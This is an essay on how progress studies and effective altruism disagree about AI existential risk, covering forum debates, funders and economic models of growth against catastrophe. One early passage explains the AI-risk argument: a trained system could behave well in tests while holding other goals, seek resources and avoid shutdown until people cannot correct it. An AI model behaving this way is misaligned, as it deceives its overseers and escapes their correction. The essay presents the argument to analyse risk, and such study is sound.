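# Progress studies and effective altruism on AI risk, and the position of the Roots of Progress Institute

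## The two movements and the question that divides them

Progress studies is a loose intellectual movement whose members study how scientific, technological and economic progress happens and want more of it. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning, often quantitative, to find where effort and money do the most good. Both developed among Californian programmers and policy-minded economists, and members of both consider the Industrial Revolution one of the best things that have happened to humanity. But many effective altruists think that some future technologies, above all advanced artificial intelligence, could end civilisation, while progress advocates tend to worry more that progress will gradually stop.

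### Progress studies

The name "progress studies" dates from July 2019, when Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen published *We Need a New Science of Progress* in *The Atlantic*. They defined progress as "the combination of economic, technological, scientific, cultural, and organizational advancement" that has raised living standards over the past couple of centuries. They wrote that scholars already studied parts of it, but in separate fields. For example, psychometricians, sociologists, anthropologists and education researchers all know something about finding and training talented students, but they rarely attend the same conferences. Collison and Cowen wanted a school of thought that would change what academics and funders choose to work on, not new university departments. They wanted it to prescribe as well as explain, which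 made it "closer to medicine than biology".

They based their case for urgency on how growth compounds over a generation. If living standards rise by 1 percent a year, children reach adulthood 35 percent better off than their parents, and at 3 percent a year they are about 2.5 times as well off. As evidence that people can change the growth rate, they cited research on particular institutions. One study found that long-term grants from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute made scientists 96 percent more likely to produce breakthrough work, and another found that management training raised the productivity of Italian firms by 49 percent over 15 years. These results cover only laboratories and firms, and fall well short of showing that anyone can change a whole country's growth rate.

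The essay rested on a belief that progress has slowed. Cowen had argued in his 2011 book *The Great Stagnation* that the United States was stuck on a "technological plateau", as Jon Baskin recalled when interviewing him for *The Point*. Jason Crawford, now the movement's best-known spokesman, dates the start of the slowdown to about 1970.

Crawford was a software engineering manager and startup founder. According to his site, The Roots of Progress began in 2017 as a blog and side project. It became his full-time work after the *Atlantic* essay, and he launched it as a nonprofit in August 2021. Now called the Roots of Progress Institute, it runs a fellowship for writers, an annual conference and an online forum, and lists Collison and Cowen as its advisers. Its stated mission is to establish "a new philosophy of progress for the 21st century". Crawford's book on that philosophy, *The Techno-Humanist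 Manifesto*, is forthcoming from MIT Press. He has never much liked the term "progress studies", which sounds more academic than the movement is, and prefers "the progress movement". The movement includes libertarians who treat growth as a moral imperative, left-leaning advocates of building more, campaigners for new housing, and reformers of scientific institutions.

### Effective altruism and existential risk

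Crawford describes the history of effective altruism as a sequence in which each idea led to the next. The philosopher Peter Singer argued that a true altruist would give to the desperately poor, and technologists then made spreadsheets of lives saved per dollar. Philosophers extended the concern to future people, and someone noticed that extinction would prevent those people from existing. Clara Collier, editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, corrected him in their 2024 dialogue, *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!* According to Collier, the strands developed in parallel, from roughly 2007 to 2009. At Oxford, Will MacAskill and Toby Ord were developing Giving What We Can, which was then devoted to global poverty. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld were working out that GiveWell, their charity evaluator, should also concentrate on poverty. Meanwhile, Eliezer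 Yudkowsky was debating the economist Robin Hanson over whether superintelligent AI would lead to human extinction.

Collier conceded that this might look like a nitpick, but it bears on the whole dispute. If Crawford's chain were right, worry about AI would depend on its last and most speculative link, and anyone who rejected longtermism could also stop worrying about AI. Collier is not a longtermist, but she worries about AI because she expects technologies of the next few decades to matter a great deal.

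Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent destruction of humanity's potential. A lasting global tyranny could qualify, but a war that killed a billion people might not if civilisation recovered.

The argument that advanced AI poses such a risk starts from how developers make it. They train a system on data and feedback rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, so nobody specifies its goals exactly. Testing gives only weak reassurance, because a system with the wrong goals could behave well in order to pass. Gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would help such a system towards almost any goal, and if it became better than people at research, planning and persuasion, they might be unable to correct it. AI Impacts'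 *Let's think about slowing down AI* bluntly describes the fear that somebody will build a machine that takes over the world and kills everyone. Engineers usually learn safety from accidents, but the first serious accident with such a system might leave nobody alive to learn from it.

### The exchange of 2021

Members of the two movements first discussed their views at length on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. On 31 May 2021 Max Daniel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, posted *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA*, a summary he called somewhat cartoonish. He thought the camps were probably closer to each other than either was to any other popular worldview. In his account, they mostly agreed about the past, though EAs would rank the Manhattan Project and the hydrogen bomb with the Industrial Revolution because they gave humanity the means to destroy itself.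 Progress advocates feared that growth would soon end. Longtermists expected it to speed up anyway, chiefly through AI, and feared that people would mismanage it, so they wanted to accelerate protective technologies and slow dangerous ones. EAs found progress advocates too indiscriminately optimistic, while progress advocates thought the risks were either unreal or impossible to reduce except by encouraging innovation in general.

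Crawford called this a good characterisation and posted his own question, *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* (2021), where XR stands for existential risk. He asked readers to picture all of humanity in a car on the highway of progress. Both sides think the trip is good, and that going faster would be better as long as nobody crashes. The existential-risk side thinks the car is out of control and wants the driver to get a better grip on the wheel before accelerating, and perhaps to slow down in the meantime. The progress side thinks the car is already losing speed and wants to focus on the accelerator, though it sees steering as a secondary need.

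Crawford had four questions about the other side. He asked whether its members would accept any sacrifice, however large, to reduce existential risk, whether they regarded technology as bad until proven good, and what the "moral progress" they wanted would consist of. He also asked why, in the car analogy, they never discussed the other passengers, some of whom were yelling to turn the car round. He supported specific safety work, and even a short moratorium in a field where researchers had safety problems to solve, but he could not follow the step from there to "we shouldn't try to speed up technological progress".

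Most of those who answered denied taking that step. Rohin Shah, who researches AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), replied under Daniel's post that he favoured progress overall and saw fear of it only in specific areas, such as artificial general intelligence and certain kinds of biology. A respondent to Crawford's crux post argued that known technology could not yet kill most of the world's population with bioweapons, so delay in that field would allow time for better defences. On AI, the same respondent preferred funding alignment research to a "diffuse and ineffective effort to slow the technology", which others would develop anyway. Even people worried about extinction had likewise long dismissed slowing AI as a strategy, according to an AI Impacts essay. In 2021, then, Crawford was mostly arguing against a position that few of his respondents held. By 2024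 he could point to more examples, because calls to pause AI were common.

They did think that an extra dollar does more for safety than for growth, even if growth is good. One person noted in reply that the world already spends about 2 percent of its output on research and development and almost nothing on reducing existential risk. Ord had suggested 0.1 percent as a reasonable target, which is about what people spend on ice cream and was roughly a thousand times what was being spent at the time.

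Applied Divinity Studies, a pseudonymous blogger with ties to both movements, quoted a 2003 argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Galaxies last for billions of years, and one percent of a billion years is ten million. So for a utilitarian counting expected future lives, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth delaying progress by more than ten million years. By the same reasoning, a cut of 0.001 percentage points would justify a delay of 10,000 years. Crawford suspected that this was a "Pascal's mugging", an argument in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff overrides everything else. Applied Divinity Studies accepted the trade in the abstract, but added that anyone asking for a billion dollars could claim a 0.001 percent chance of success. Another respondent rejected a much longer delay, ten million years, for the same 0.001-point cut.

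Several people objected that the risk was not tiny, since Ord put it at about one in six for this century. Crawford reasonably answered that this is the size of the danger, while a decision should depend on how much a given programme would reduce it, and at what cost. One commenter guessed that the AI safety community could reduce the risk by about three percentage points, though nobody in the thread offered evidence for that figure. If it is roughly right, the charge of mugging fails, because people ordinarily act on chances of that size.

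This led to the sharpest dispute of the exchange. Crawford wrote under Daniel's post that it was much more obvious that people could raise growth by one or two points a year than that they could stop an AI catastrophe. He argued that growth has a history, data and economic theory, and that reformers can experiment and correct their mistakes, whereas an AI catastrophe lies in the future and would allow no second try. Shah granted that AI safety work might be ten times likelier to be misdirected, but called a figure of a thousand times indefensible. He pointed out that neither side can directly test what it cares about, whether by building a superintelligence to see if it is safe or by running a policy on the whole world to see if output rises. Both must use proxies, and he argued that those for AI are quicker because a researcher can test a proposal on an existing system in hours or weeks.

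Shah's argument is stronger, and Crawford's own premises support it. A rise of two percentage points is the entire difference between the 1 percent and 3 percent growth futures in the founding essay. If growth has disappointed for fifty years in countries that badly wanted it, raising it that much cannot be obviously easy. Crawford does have the advantage in historical data, as Shah conceded.

The two sides also disagreed about how far ahead to look. Ben Eisenpress suggested that progress studies tacitly assumes a short future, and cited Cowen's guess that advanced civilisation has perhaps another 600 or 700 years. Crawford said this was not his view. He wanted civilisation to last for millions or billions of years, and thought the growth rate was what mattered. Daniel replied that over 500 years, growth of 3 percent gives about 21 doublings and growth of 2 percent about 14, a difference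 of roughly a hundredfold. Over millions of years, he argued, the difference vanishes because growth at such rates must run into physical limits. At the current rate, the economy would multiply by 10²⁰⁰ in ten thousand years, and there are only about 10⁷⁰ atoms in the galaxy. Faster growth would only reach the limits sooner, while extinction would forfeit everything after it. Crawford said he did not trust anyone to extrapolate over so many orders of magnitude, and asked whether claims about such a distant future should be discounted because we know so little about it.

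One commenter on the crux post tried to model the disagreement. The model assumed that the quality of humanity's large projects follows a bell curve and that bad projects do far more harm than good projects do good. The expected value of the world came out mildly negative when the average project was 0.6 standard deviations above neutral, and mildly positive when it was 0.7. The commenter used invented numbers to show that whether more progress in general is good can depend on a quantity that nobody knows how to measure.

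Whitaker's *The Crux*, a series of posts answering Crawford, argued in December 2021 that the two communities should collaborate. An earlier part of the series warned against telling the story as a grand clash between people driving history forward and people grinding it to a halt.

### Shared people and money

The supposed clash had not stopped funders close to effective altruism from supporting Crawford's organisation. According to the EA Forum's *The Roots of Progress*, by 2022 it had received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy, as well as from Cowen's grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

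Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, grew out of a partnership with GiveWell and mainly directs the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In March 2025 it announced a fund of at least $120 million over three years to speed up growth and scientific progress and to lower the cost of living. Coefficient Giving's *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance & Growth Fund* (2025) records $60 million from the couple's foundation Good Ventures and a contribution from Collison. The organisation had previously given almost $27 million to housing reform and over $20 million to innovation policy. The new fund would also support progress studies and the related "abundance" movement, which wants governments to remove barriers to building homes, energy and infrastructure. In April 2025 the fund gave the Roots of Progress Institute $100,000 for its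 second conference, according to the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *Roots of Progress Institute*.

The fund has since gained a permanent team under the economist Matt Clancy, whose newsletter Collison lists among the early responses to the 2019 essay. The two causes moved closer still in July 2026, when Coefficient Giving put Caleb Watney in charge of both the fund and grants on US AI policy (*Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). Watney came from the Institute for Progress, a think tank he had co-founded to accelerate science and industry. Open Philanthropy was one of its first donors.

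The same funder has committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 to 2028 (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*), nearly forty times the size of the growth fund. In *New Documents Detail Nine-Figure, Silicon Valley–Funded Abundance Movement*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026), a critic outside both movements, drew on a leaked fundraising pitch to portray the abundance movement as a project of Silicon Valley elites.

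A donor can back both growth and safety without deciding which matters more, or whether one undermines the other. Those answers depend first on whether faster growth raises or lowers the total risk of catastrophe, and the 2021 thread produced guesses in both directions. They also depend on whether anyone can estimate the danger from a technology that does not yet exist and steer its development well enough to be worthwhile. The remaining disagreement is about values, so evidence can narrow it but not settle it. Crawford, who calls himself an enlightened egoist, gives more weight to people now alive than to those who might exist in a million years. Someone who counts them equally could accept all his facts and still want to slow progress.

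## Whether faster growth raises or lowers existential risk

Since 2003, philosophers and economists have built several models of how the pace of progress affects the chance of catastrophe. Most of them include a hazard rate and a discount rate. The hazard rate is the chance per year of an existential catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The discount rate is the percentage by which a benefit's value falls for each year it is delayed.

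### What a delay has to buy

The longtermist case for patience began with *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), which argues that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technology. The paper estimates how many people could live if civilisation spread through the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies with roughly 10¹³ stars. If each star supported ten billion biological humans, every second of delay would forgo more than ten trillion lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second. These losses seem to give a utilitarian an overwhelming reason to speed up technology, but extinction would forfeit all of those lives and a delay only a tiny fraction of them. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of over ten million years, which is the trade quoted in the 2021 exchange.

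The trade depends on giving the distant future nearly full weight. A made-up example, which comes from none of the published models, shows how much. Let p be the chance that civilisation survives the arrival of some dangerous technology, D the gain in that chance from waiting one year, and d the discount rate. The good future starts a year later, so it is worth only (1 − d) times as much. Delay pays when

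(p + D)(1 − d) > p.

With p = 0.9 and d = 2 percent, a year's delay is worthwhile only if D exceeds about 1.8 percentage points. A five-year delay would have to raise the chance of survival from 90 percent to more than 99.5 percent, and a six-year delay would not be worthwhile even if it made survival certain. If d is one in a billion, a gain of about one in a billion is enough. Two people who agree on every fact about the technology can therefore differ by a factor of about twenty million on how much a year's delay must increase the chance of survival to be worthwhile.

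The example ignores the people who would die during the delay and the rivals who might carry on regardless. It treats D as known, though nobody has measured it, and assumes that the world is otherwise safe. Suppose other dangers carry a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, and the new technology would end them if it arrived safely. Then even for someone with almost no discount rate, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it increased safety by at least about 0.09 percentage points, a million times more than before. A low discount rate is no longer enough to justify delay, because waiting also carries risk.

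### Getting through the dangerous period

Philip Trammell, an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor and writer on AI, built the model in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) around that last point. They first assume that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. If X is the sum of the hazard rate over all future time, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is e⁻ˣ. If the hazard rate stays at 0.1 percent a year for ever, X is infinite and a catastrophe is certain eventually, with even odds of one within about 700 years. Civilisation has a chance of lasting for ever only if the hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough to keep X finite.

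Stopping progress at today's level would be fatal in the long run. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924 again and again. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but each replay would bring back the nuclear standoffs and biological dangers of the past century, and one of them would presumably end in disaster. If progress does lead to safety, faster progress means less time at each dangerous level. A society that spends twenty years at a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year faces a total risk of about 2 percent. Moving twice as fast would reduce that to about 1 percent.

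So far nothing in the model explains why advanced technology should become safe. The second step supplies a reason. Let A be the most that society could consume with its technology, and x the share it actually consumes, so that 1 − x is what it gives up for safety, whether through spending or through bans on risky production. The hazard rate is

δ = k Aᵅ xᵝ,

where k is a constant, β is greater than α, and both are positive. Better technology raises the danger if society takes no more care than before. But because β is greater than α, a society that holds its consumption steady and puts all its new capacity into safety can bring the danger down. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also set β above 1, which gives safety spending diminishing returns.

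A planner then chooses x to trade consumption against survival. While people are poor, extra consumption does them a lot of good and the future they would lose is worth less, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rate climbs. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less and staying alive matters more, so the planner starts spending on safety and the hazard rate begins to fall. Economists call such a rise and fall a Kuznets curve, a pattern often used to describe pollution. The hazard rate follows this curve only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly as people get richer. The usual measure of how quickly it falls is γ, and long-run survival is possible only if γ is above 1.

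The *Summary* of David Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* on the EA Forum records the objection that Aschenbrenner's first version, from 2020, treats consumption as the cause of the danger, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology itself. The 2024 version makes technology the cause and still produces the curve.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner ran a simulation with growth and discount rates of 2 percent, γ of 1.5, and a present hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year. In it, the hazard rate peaks around 2049, and the chance of long-run survival from 2024 is about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead in all technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

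This gain is modest. By the same arithmetic, a one-year jump adds less than 0.07 points. If bringing AI forward by a year made its arrival even a tenth of a point more dangerous, the extra risk would cancel the benefit of bringing everything else forward. The model also involves heavy safety spending. The paper's formulas imply that the share of potential consumption people keep falls by at least 1.2 percent a year after the peak, so within sixty years society gives up at least half of what it could consume. Even then, the hazard rate eventually takes about 170 years to halve. Anyone who cites the paper against regulation misreads it, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn against that reading, naming the investor Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto.

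### Where AI may break the model

James Pethokoukis, a pro-growth writer, argued in his newsletter post *AI acceleration* that moving faster can reduce the risk from AI. If developing AI safely takes ten steps, he wrote, taking them in five years instead of twenty means less time exposed to the risk. This is right if the risk builds up with each year. But the risk may come from the steps themselves, such as switching on a more capable system for the first time. In that case, ten steps carry the same total risk at any speed, or more if developers in a hurry check each one less carefully.

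Trammell and Aschenbrenner call danger of this kind transition risk, as opposed to the state risk of living with technology that already exists. They model it by letting the hazard rate depend on the speed of technological change raised to a power, ζ. Without a policy response, acceleration lowers total risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged at 1 and raises it above 1. Good policy can push that threshold well above 1 once society is spending on safety, because faster change prompts more caution. They concede that their formula exaggerates this effect, since it lets one safety measure cover many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases can do that, but safety equipment has to be installed in every laboratory. Testing AI for dangerous behaviour seems closer to the laboratory equipment, because each new system has to be tested.

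The main result also assumes that everything relevant to risk speeds up together. But alignment research and new institutions may take years however fast computers improve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety improves only as time passes. In that example, survival is possible if technology advances slowly enough, but accelerating past a certain point makes catastrophe certain. The assumption that everything speeds up together seems to me the one most likely to fail for AI, because more computing power can make a system more capable before anyone has worked out how to control it.

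A contributor to the EA Forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggested that the argument fails if the peak of danger ahead is high enough, as it might be with advanced AI. Within the model, however, a high peak is a reason to cross it quickly, because society has to cross it anyway. The contributor's better point was that society could lower the peak by spending more on safety without slowing growth, which the contributor said most people worried about existential risk were already trying to do.

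The simulated planner sees the danger and adjusts at once, but if the hazard from AI jumped within months, governments might notice too late to respond. No single planner controls AI development, either. A company that slows down bears the burden of its caution alone, while everyone shares the benefit. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competing firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner, but can either raise or lower the risk of doom, depending on which side of a cutoff the firms are on. The paper finds that consolidation, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public competitor help in some circumstances.

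In the revised *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) now look for the safest rate of growth. They conclude that the rate that minimises total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, faster growth increases transition risk if danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, so the safest rate may have an upper limit. The newsletter's author, Web Smith, took the paper to mean that danger should be outrun. But the safest rate could be above zero and still be below the present one, particularly for AI.

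### Bringing the danger forward

Clancy, who leads the team behind Coefficient Giving's growth fund, asked the same question about science. He opens his later summary, *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks*, by asking whether we should make scientific institutions more effective, as Collison and Cowen had urged. In Good Ventures' excerpt from the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, he supposes that better peer review speeds up science by 10 percent. After ten years, science would be a year ahead, so a cheap and dangerous genetic engineering technology due in year ten would arrive in year nine.

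In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Clancy (2023) weighed gains in health and income against the harm from engineered pandemics, using estimates from a forecasting tournament. He found strongly positive returns to science when he left out events that would end advanced civilisation. When he included them, the result depended on which forecasters he believed and how much he valued the long-run future. Clancy's example concerns when a new danger begins. If science brings that date forward by a year, the world is exposed for an extra year, unless science also brings forward the defences. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a leap ahead shortens the dangerous period as a whole.

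Whether faster growth is worth the risk can depend on how much weight one gives future generations. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the new technology carries a 0.01 percent chance each year of killing everyone. In a world of eight billion people, one more year of exposure means about 800,000 expected deaths. Getting better medicine and higher incomes a year earlier could plausibly outweigh those deaths, but for someone who counts future generations in full, it could not outweigh the same chance of losing all of them.

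In *On the value of advancing progress* (2024), Toby Ord identifies a gap in the case for progress that appears even without an estimate of the hazard rate. He considers what would happen if all forms of progress came a year earlier, which would shift the rising curve of quality of life over time one year to the left. If humanity's end comes on a fixed date, as it would with some natural disaster, people skip a year at today's quality of life and gain one at the much higher quality of the final years. If the end also comes a year earlier, they skip the same year and gain nothing.

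Suppose that life just before humanity's end would be a hundred times as good as it is now. Advancing progress by one year would then gain the equivalent of 99 years of life at today's quality if the date of the end stayed fixed, and lose one if the end came a year sooner. On these invented figures, advancing progress still looks worthwhile if we are simply unsure which of the two cases holds. But if the end came two years sooner, the loss would be 101 years. The case for progress therefore depends on progress bringing the end forward only slightly, if at all, and Ord complains that we know very little about whether that is so.

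An advocate could reply that near-term benefits are enough if society discounts the future. According to a passage reproduced in the Progress Forum question *Responses to Toby Ord's 'critique' of progress studies?*, Ord thinks this would turn the case into "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". He would rather people learn how progress and extinction are connected, or advance some kinds of progress relative to others.

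### How much risk the benefits could justify

A policy can raise existential risk and still be worth adopting. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk society should accept in return for the growth AI might bring. He supposes that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but carries a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption. In his model, that multiple rises as people grow richer, and society should keep using the AI until the multiple equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

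At a risk of 1 percent a year, society should stop using AI once a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. If γ is 1, so that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, society reaches that point after 40 years. Survivors are then 55 times richer, but the total chance of extinction is one in three. If γ is 2, society should stop after only 4.5 years, with a total extinction risk of 4 percent. At a risk of 2 percent a year, the stopping point falls to five times consumption. A year of life is already worth six times consumption, so society should never start. Jones calls both risk figures completely made up, so these results are not forecasts.

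He then replaced the yearly risk with a single gamble taken when society adopts the technology. For several cases, the table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting. "Infinite consumption" is his extreme version of an economic singularity. Halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
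|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies little risk, because well-being has an upper limit and people in rich countries are already fairly near it. Longer life justifies much more risk, since it directly offsets the risk of death.

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable existential risk. In the infinite-consumption case with γ at 2, Jones lowered the discount rate and the acceptable risk fell from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. When he assumed that AI would also halve the death rate, the same change raised it from 30.4 to 91.2 percent, because he kept the birth rate fixed and longer lives made the population grow faster forever. I would not read that as a longtermist case for taking the risk. Jones compares adopting AI now with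 never adopting it, but a longtermist could wait, make AI safer and gain the longer lives later.

Jones acknowledges that safety work might justify a delay. Tom Houlden's 2024 extension of *The AI Dilemma* added pauses to the model. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind his results on pausing. With the error corrected, some pause is optimal in the model in cases where the original results did not include one.

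### Counting only people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) returns to the question of timing but leaves out the future generations who dominated his earlier argument. He had already noted in 2003 that someone concerned only with existing people should care more about speed, since those people must live long enough to benefit. The 2026 paper compares AI development to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would therefore give them a higher life expectancy than never launching it, if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent.

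That figure is a break-even point for life expectancy, and it is sensitive to its assumptions. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the break-even risk would be one in three. Applying a 3 percent discount rate, which Bostrom uses elsewhere in the paper, to the original choice lowers the break-even risk to about 44 percent.

His more useful models calculate when to launch. Waiting lets safety research reduce the risk, but people keep dying in the meantime. Most of the optimal delays are a few years or less, though they are longer when the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. If the risk is extreme and safety hardly improves at all, the best choice is never to launch. Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because a short wait is enough. Very slow progress usually does too, because waiting achieves little.

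Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI, when they can finally study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, it is therefore best to move quickly to that point and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. An even better policy is to adjust the launch date to the results of safety tests, launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting longer if it fails. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

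The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, criticised the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. His criticism fits the 97 percent calculation better than the later models, some of which imply waiting for years. In the online post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom told readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and said he had set aside the perspective of reducing existential risk for its own sake. Others do base their case for acceleration on the interests of people now alive. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, justifies it largely by the medicine and prosperity he expects it to bring to billions of them.

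Even those billions of people would disagree about when superintelligence should arrive. By Bostrom's reasoning, people who are old or seriously ill should want it sooner than people who are young and healthy, because they are less likely to survive the wait. People whose lives are going badly also have less to lose by taking the risk.

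## Whether AI risk can be forecast, technology steered, and whose welfare counts

Economists who model growth and existential risk need an estimate of how dangerous AI is, and they often have to invent one. Tyler Cowen thinks nobody can do much better. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen, March 2023), he pointed out that no one at the start of printing or of fossil fuels foresaw how either would change the world. He recommended "radical agnosticism" about AI, the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He also distrusted the way people argue themselves into alarm. Because destruction is easier to describe than the workings of a society, he argued, people become gloomier the longer they reason about the future from a blank slate.

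Cowen expected readers to ask whether they should board a plane without knowing whether it could land, and replied that they could not stay on the ground. He thought Americans' decades of physical safety and slow technological change were ending with or without AI. Since upheaval was coming anyway, he argued, Americans might as well get cheap intelligence out of it, which could help with other existential risks and prolong their country's lead over China. He saw no prospect of an international agreement. "We should take the plunge", he concluded, though he supports alignment research and has paid for some of it through Emergent Ventures.

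The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, he argues, nobody could predict what it would do, but that would not make it safe. Past cases don't settle the matter either. None of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. But by Alexander's count, a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, which suggests a risk near 100 percent. Choosing between these comparisons requires the detailed argument about AI that Cowen wanted to avoid. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want and giving extinction a one percent chance doesn't help, because the items are not equally likely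 and anyone can lengthen the list.

Alexander is right that ignorance gives no reassurance, but his rule for handling it is unreliable. He says that someone with no information about a statement should assign it a 50 percent probability. "AI kills everyone", "AI makes everyone rich" and "AI changes little" cannot all be 50 percent likely, so the probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities, just as they did with the aliens. His estimate of a 33 percent chance of extinction comes from thinking about AI in particular, and he does not derive it in the post.

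He also doesn't answer Cowen's point about the end of stasis. That point is weaker than it looks, because a world that took five more years to develop AI would still be changing. Cowen also breaks his own rule when he predicts that the good from radical technological change will considerably outweigh the bad.

Crawford took a milder version of Cowen's position in his 2024 dialogue with Collier. He said that effective altruists consider it almost mandatory to put a probability on any claim, whereas progress advocates are more likely to invoke Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty too deep to assign a meaningful probability. For that reason, they refuse to give a p(doom), a person's stated probability of advanced AI causing an existential catastrophe.

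Collier also criticised p(doom). She had heard people discuss it when one meant extinction and the other meant humans confined to Earth as a lush nature reserve. She agreed that the numbers can give a false sense of rigour, but not that the risk is unknowable. Most arguments for the risk start from existing systems and look ahead a few years or decades. She said that applying Knightian uncertainty to them requires believing that nobody can tell whether the singularity is coming or another few centuries of business as usual. A sceptic could instead say that the case against doom is overwhelming, but would then have to argue for it on the evidence.

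People who decline to estimate the risk from AI still make choices that imply an estimate. Suppose a measure would end the danger from AI but sacrifice 1 percent of everything people value about the future. Anyone who rejects it is acting as if the danger were below 1 percent. Crawford could fairly answer that no real measure has effects known this precisely, and that it is wiser to take precautions that would help in many different futures. He takes roughly this approach when he supports testing AI models before release but gives no estimate of the risk.

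### The forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to try to find out how well people can estimate such risks. About half of the 169 participants were experts on particular dangers, and about half were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions, mainly in geopolitics and economics. Participants first forecast individually, then worked in teams to revise their forecasts and write out their reasons, with prizes for good reasoning. Because the organisers could not wait until 2100 to score the long-range forecasts, they also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts on those questions and rewarded those who came closest.

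The institute's account of the AI results, written with Rose Hadshar, gives these median forecasts. A catastrophe means that more than 10 percent of humans die within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the population to below 5,000.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
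| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Four months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since they ran little risk of being embarrassed by wrong answers to the long-range questions. Participants who were very worried about AI also overestimated how worried the others were.

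Much of the disagreement was about timing. Among participants who also answered a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.225 percent during the tournament, and the median expert had put it at 2 percent. In the survey, the organisers told them to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, and asked about extinction by 2200. The answers rose to 3 and 7 percent. The difference between the groups shrank from ninefold to just over twofold, although the two questions defined extinction slightly differently. The teams also argued about whether an AI could kill everyone. Sceptics said it would have little reason to hunt down the millions of people in remote places, while others replied that it might need to succeed only once.

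Although their estimates of AI risk differed eightfold, both groups would still have given AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 or of 100 new researchers. Superforecasters put nuclear war first only when the organisers asked them to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on catastrophic risk.

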